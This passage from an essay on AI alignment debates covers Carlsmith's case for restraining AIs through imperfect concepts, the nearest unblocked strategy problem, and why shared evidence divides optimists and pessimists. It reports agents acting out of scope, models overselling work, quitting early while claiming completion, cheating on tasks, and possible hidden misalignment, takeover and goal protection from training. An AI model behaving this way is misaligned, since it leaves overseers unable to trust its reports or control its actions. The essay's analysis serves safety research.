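Here V̂ and R̂ are the AI's own imperfect versions of what people value and of what counts as rogue. In the first case, the AI looks for the actions that V̂ rates most highly, which include any that it badly overrates. In the second, a mistake in R̂ does harm only if R̂ wrongly permits an action that is also the most useful one available. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between producing the most cat-like image possible and recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which an AI can do even with a rather odd concept of a cat.

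He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, provided the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations the second AI actually encounters. People can trust each other despite such differences. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

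Carlsmith also questions a step in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they argue that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. He replies that wanting power a little isn't enough to make an AI try to seize it, because the AI may dislike the means or fear what happens if it fails. Their conclusion follows only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. He thinks monitoring and limits on what an AI can access should ensure that it does have a downside for systems of intermediate ability. He most wants to make those systems safe because they could do much of the research needed for their successors.

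He wrote the essay shortly before he took a job helping to design Claude's character, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He therefore has a professional interest in the question, though his view predates the job.

### Routes that the restraints don't cover

An AI that only followed small, short-term instructions would have little use for power. But customers will want AIs that can do things like build a profitable business over several years, and rules make this harder. The AI then has a reason to look for actions that achieve nearly the same thing as a forbidden one without breaking any rule. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*, and Carlsmith counts it among the biggest problems for his approach.

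The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of AI agents obeying a rule without serving its purpose. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents kept to a limit against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of their training. His account gives no evidence that they looked for gaps in the rules. They may just have learned one prohibition better than the others.

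The number of ways an AI could go rogue matters as much as the quality of its rule against doing so. As with jailbreaks, rare exceptions to the rule are easy to find given enough attempts. An error in the AI's concept of "rogue" that is harmless at one level of ability could therefore become disastrous at a higher one, when the AI can think of far more plans. This is one reason Carlsmith wants to restrict an AI's options as well as its motives.

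An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it for a large enough prize, while one that treats the rule as absolute may refuse to do anything that carries even a tiny risk of breaking it. Carlsmith therefore favours a strong but finite weight, which developers would have to get about right. A change of ontology could also cause trouble, because an AI that learned the concept of lying within one picture of the world might later adopt a better picture in which that concept no longer applies properly. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would make this less of a problem, because a natural concept should be easier to carry over to the new picture.

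It wouldn't remove the problem of unblocked routes, however. Carlsmith points out that if the standard argument for that problem is right, it applies even to an AI with perfectly human concepts of honesty and virtue, which would take over by honest and virtuous means. Alien motives make the problem worse mainly because people find it harder to predict which routes those motives will leave unblocked.

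Carlsmith writes that his own approach, relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances of power, "seems extremely dangerous". He thinks it is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it. If people have to rely on it for early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.

### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

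Some of the disagreement is about how current models behave. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, disputes the view that they are well aligned even in ordinary use. It describes models that oversell their work, stop early while claiming to have finished, and cheat on very difficult tasks. More testing could settle much of this, but not a disagreement about what good behaviour today implies for later systems.

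Let S be the claim that today's methods will also work on far more capable systems, and E the observation that today's models mostly behave well. Then

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

Two people might both start out thinking S is 50% likely and agree that the chance of seeing E is 0.9 if S is true. One believes that methods that were going to fail later would probably be failing visibly by now, and so puts P(E | not S) at 0.3. For this person, the good behaviour raises the probability of S to 75%. The other believes that models at this level would mostly behave well whether or not S is true, and so puts P(E | not S) at 0.85. For this person, the same observation raises the probability only to about 51%, though neither of them has misread an experiment or made an arithmetic mistake.

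Hubinger gives reasons for the second person's view. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, and the misaligned models caught so far often wrote down their bad intentions. He also expects different personas to succeed in training as models become more capable. A weak model does badly when it imitates a superintelligence, so training selects characters that resemble the AIs of fiction, including some theatrical villains. A much stronger model might do best by acting as it thinks a real superintelligence would, and a misaligned character of that kind could be far better at hiding its misalignment. But pretraining data contain no examples of real superintelligent behaviour, so such a character might be incoherent and easy to catch.

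Wentworth has a different reason to discount current evidence. In the 2024 discussion, he said he expected the systems that really take off to need about one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If so, tests of current models may be weak evidence about the systems he is worried about.

Carlsmith thinks current evidence deserves more weight. He sees no obvious reason why choosing acceptable actions should be much harder to generalise than classifying images, as long as the training data are accurate and the AI isn't scheming. Much of the pessimists' case is that one or both of these conditions will fail.

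The economics blogger Nicholas Decker goes further in extrapolating from today's experience. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one cause of crashes after another without a grand theory. In reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, from September 2026, imagines him as the slave of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon learns to do neither. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength, because he has been no trouble so far. The story shows how a good record under supervision can be worthless as evidence once the balance of power changes. But it assumes that Decker wanted to escape from the start, and the dispute is about whether training leaves an AI with hidden wishes of that kind.

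Someone can also think that alignment is improving and still grow more worried. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* similarly accepts that "helpful" and "harmless" are real concepts inside models and that a little training can select them, but doubts that this will be enough for superintelligence.

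A participant in *genericmodel's shortform*, a 2026 forum discussion, complained that people took far too much comfort from how well Claude 3 Opus generalised. In this person's view, the model's good behaviour did not address any of the core problems, such as training on long tasks and supervising systems that people can't follow. The participant also found it telling that the argument relied on an old model, since newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

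Experiments could narrow the disagreement between optimists and pessimists if they reproduced the conditions that pessimists expect to cause failure. Hubinger proposes using model organisms to study training on long tasks before companies do much of it. Researchers could give small models long-running businesses to manage, vary how strongly success depends on gaining resources, and check whether the models start to protect their goals from further training. Both sides would have to write down their predictions first. Otherwise, pessimists could dismiss a good result by arguing that the models were too weak, and optimists could dismiss a bad one by arguing that the setup was artificial.
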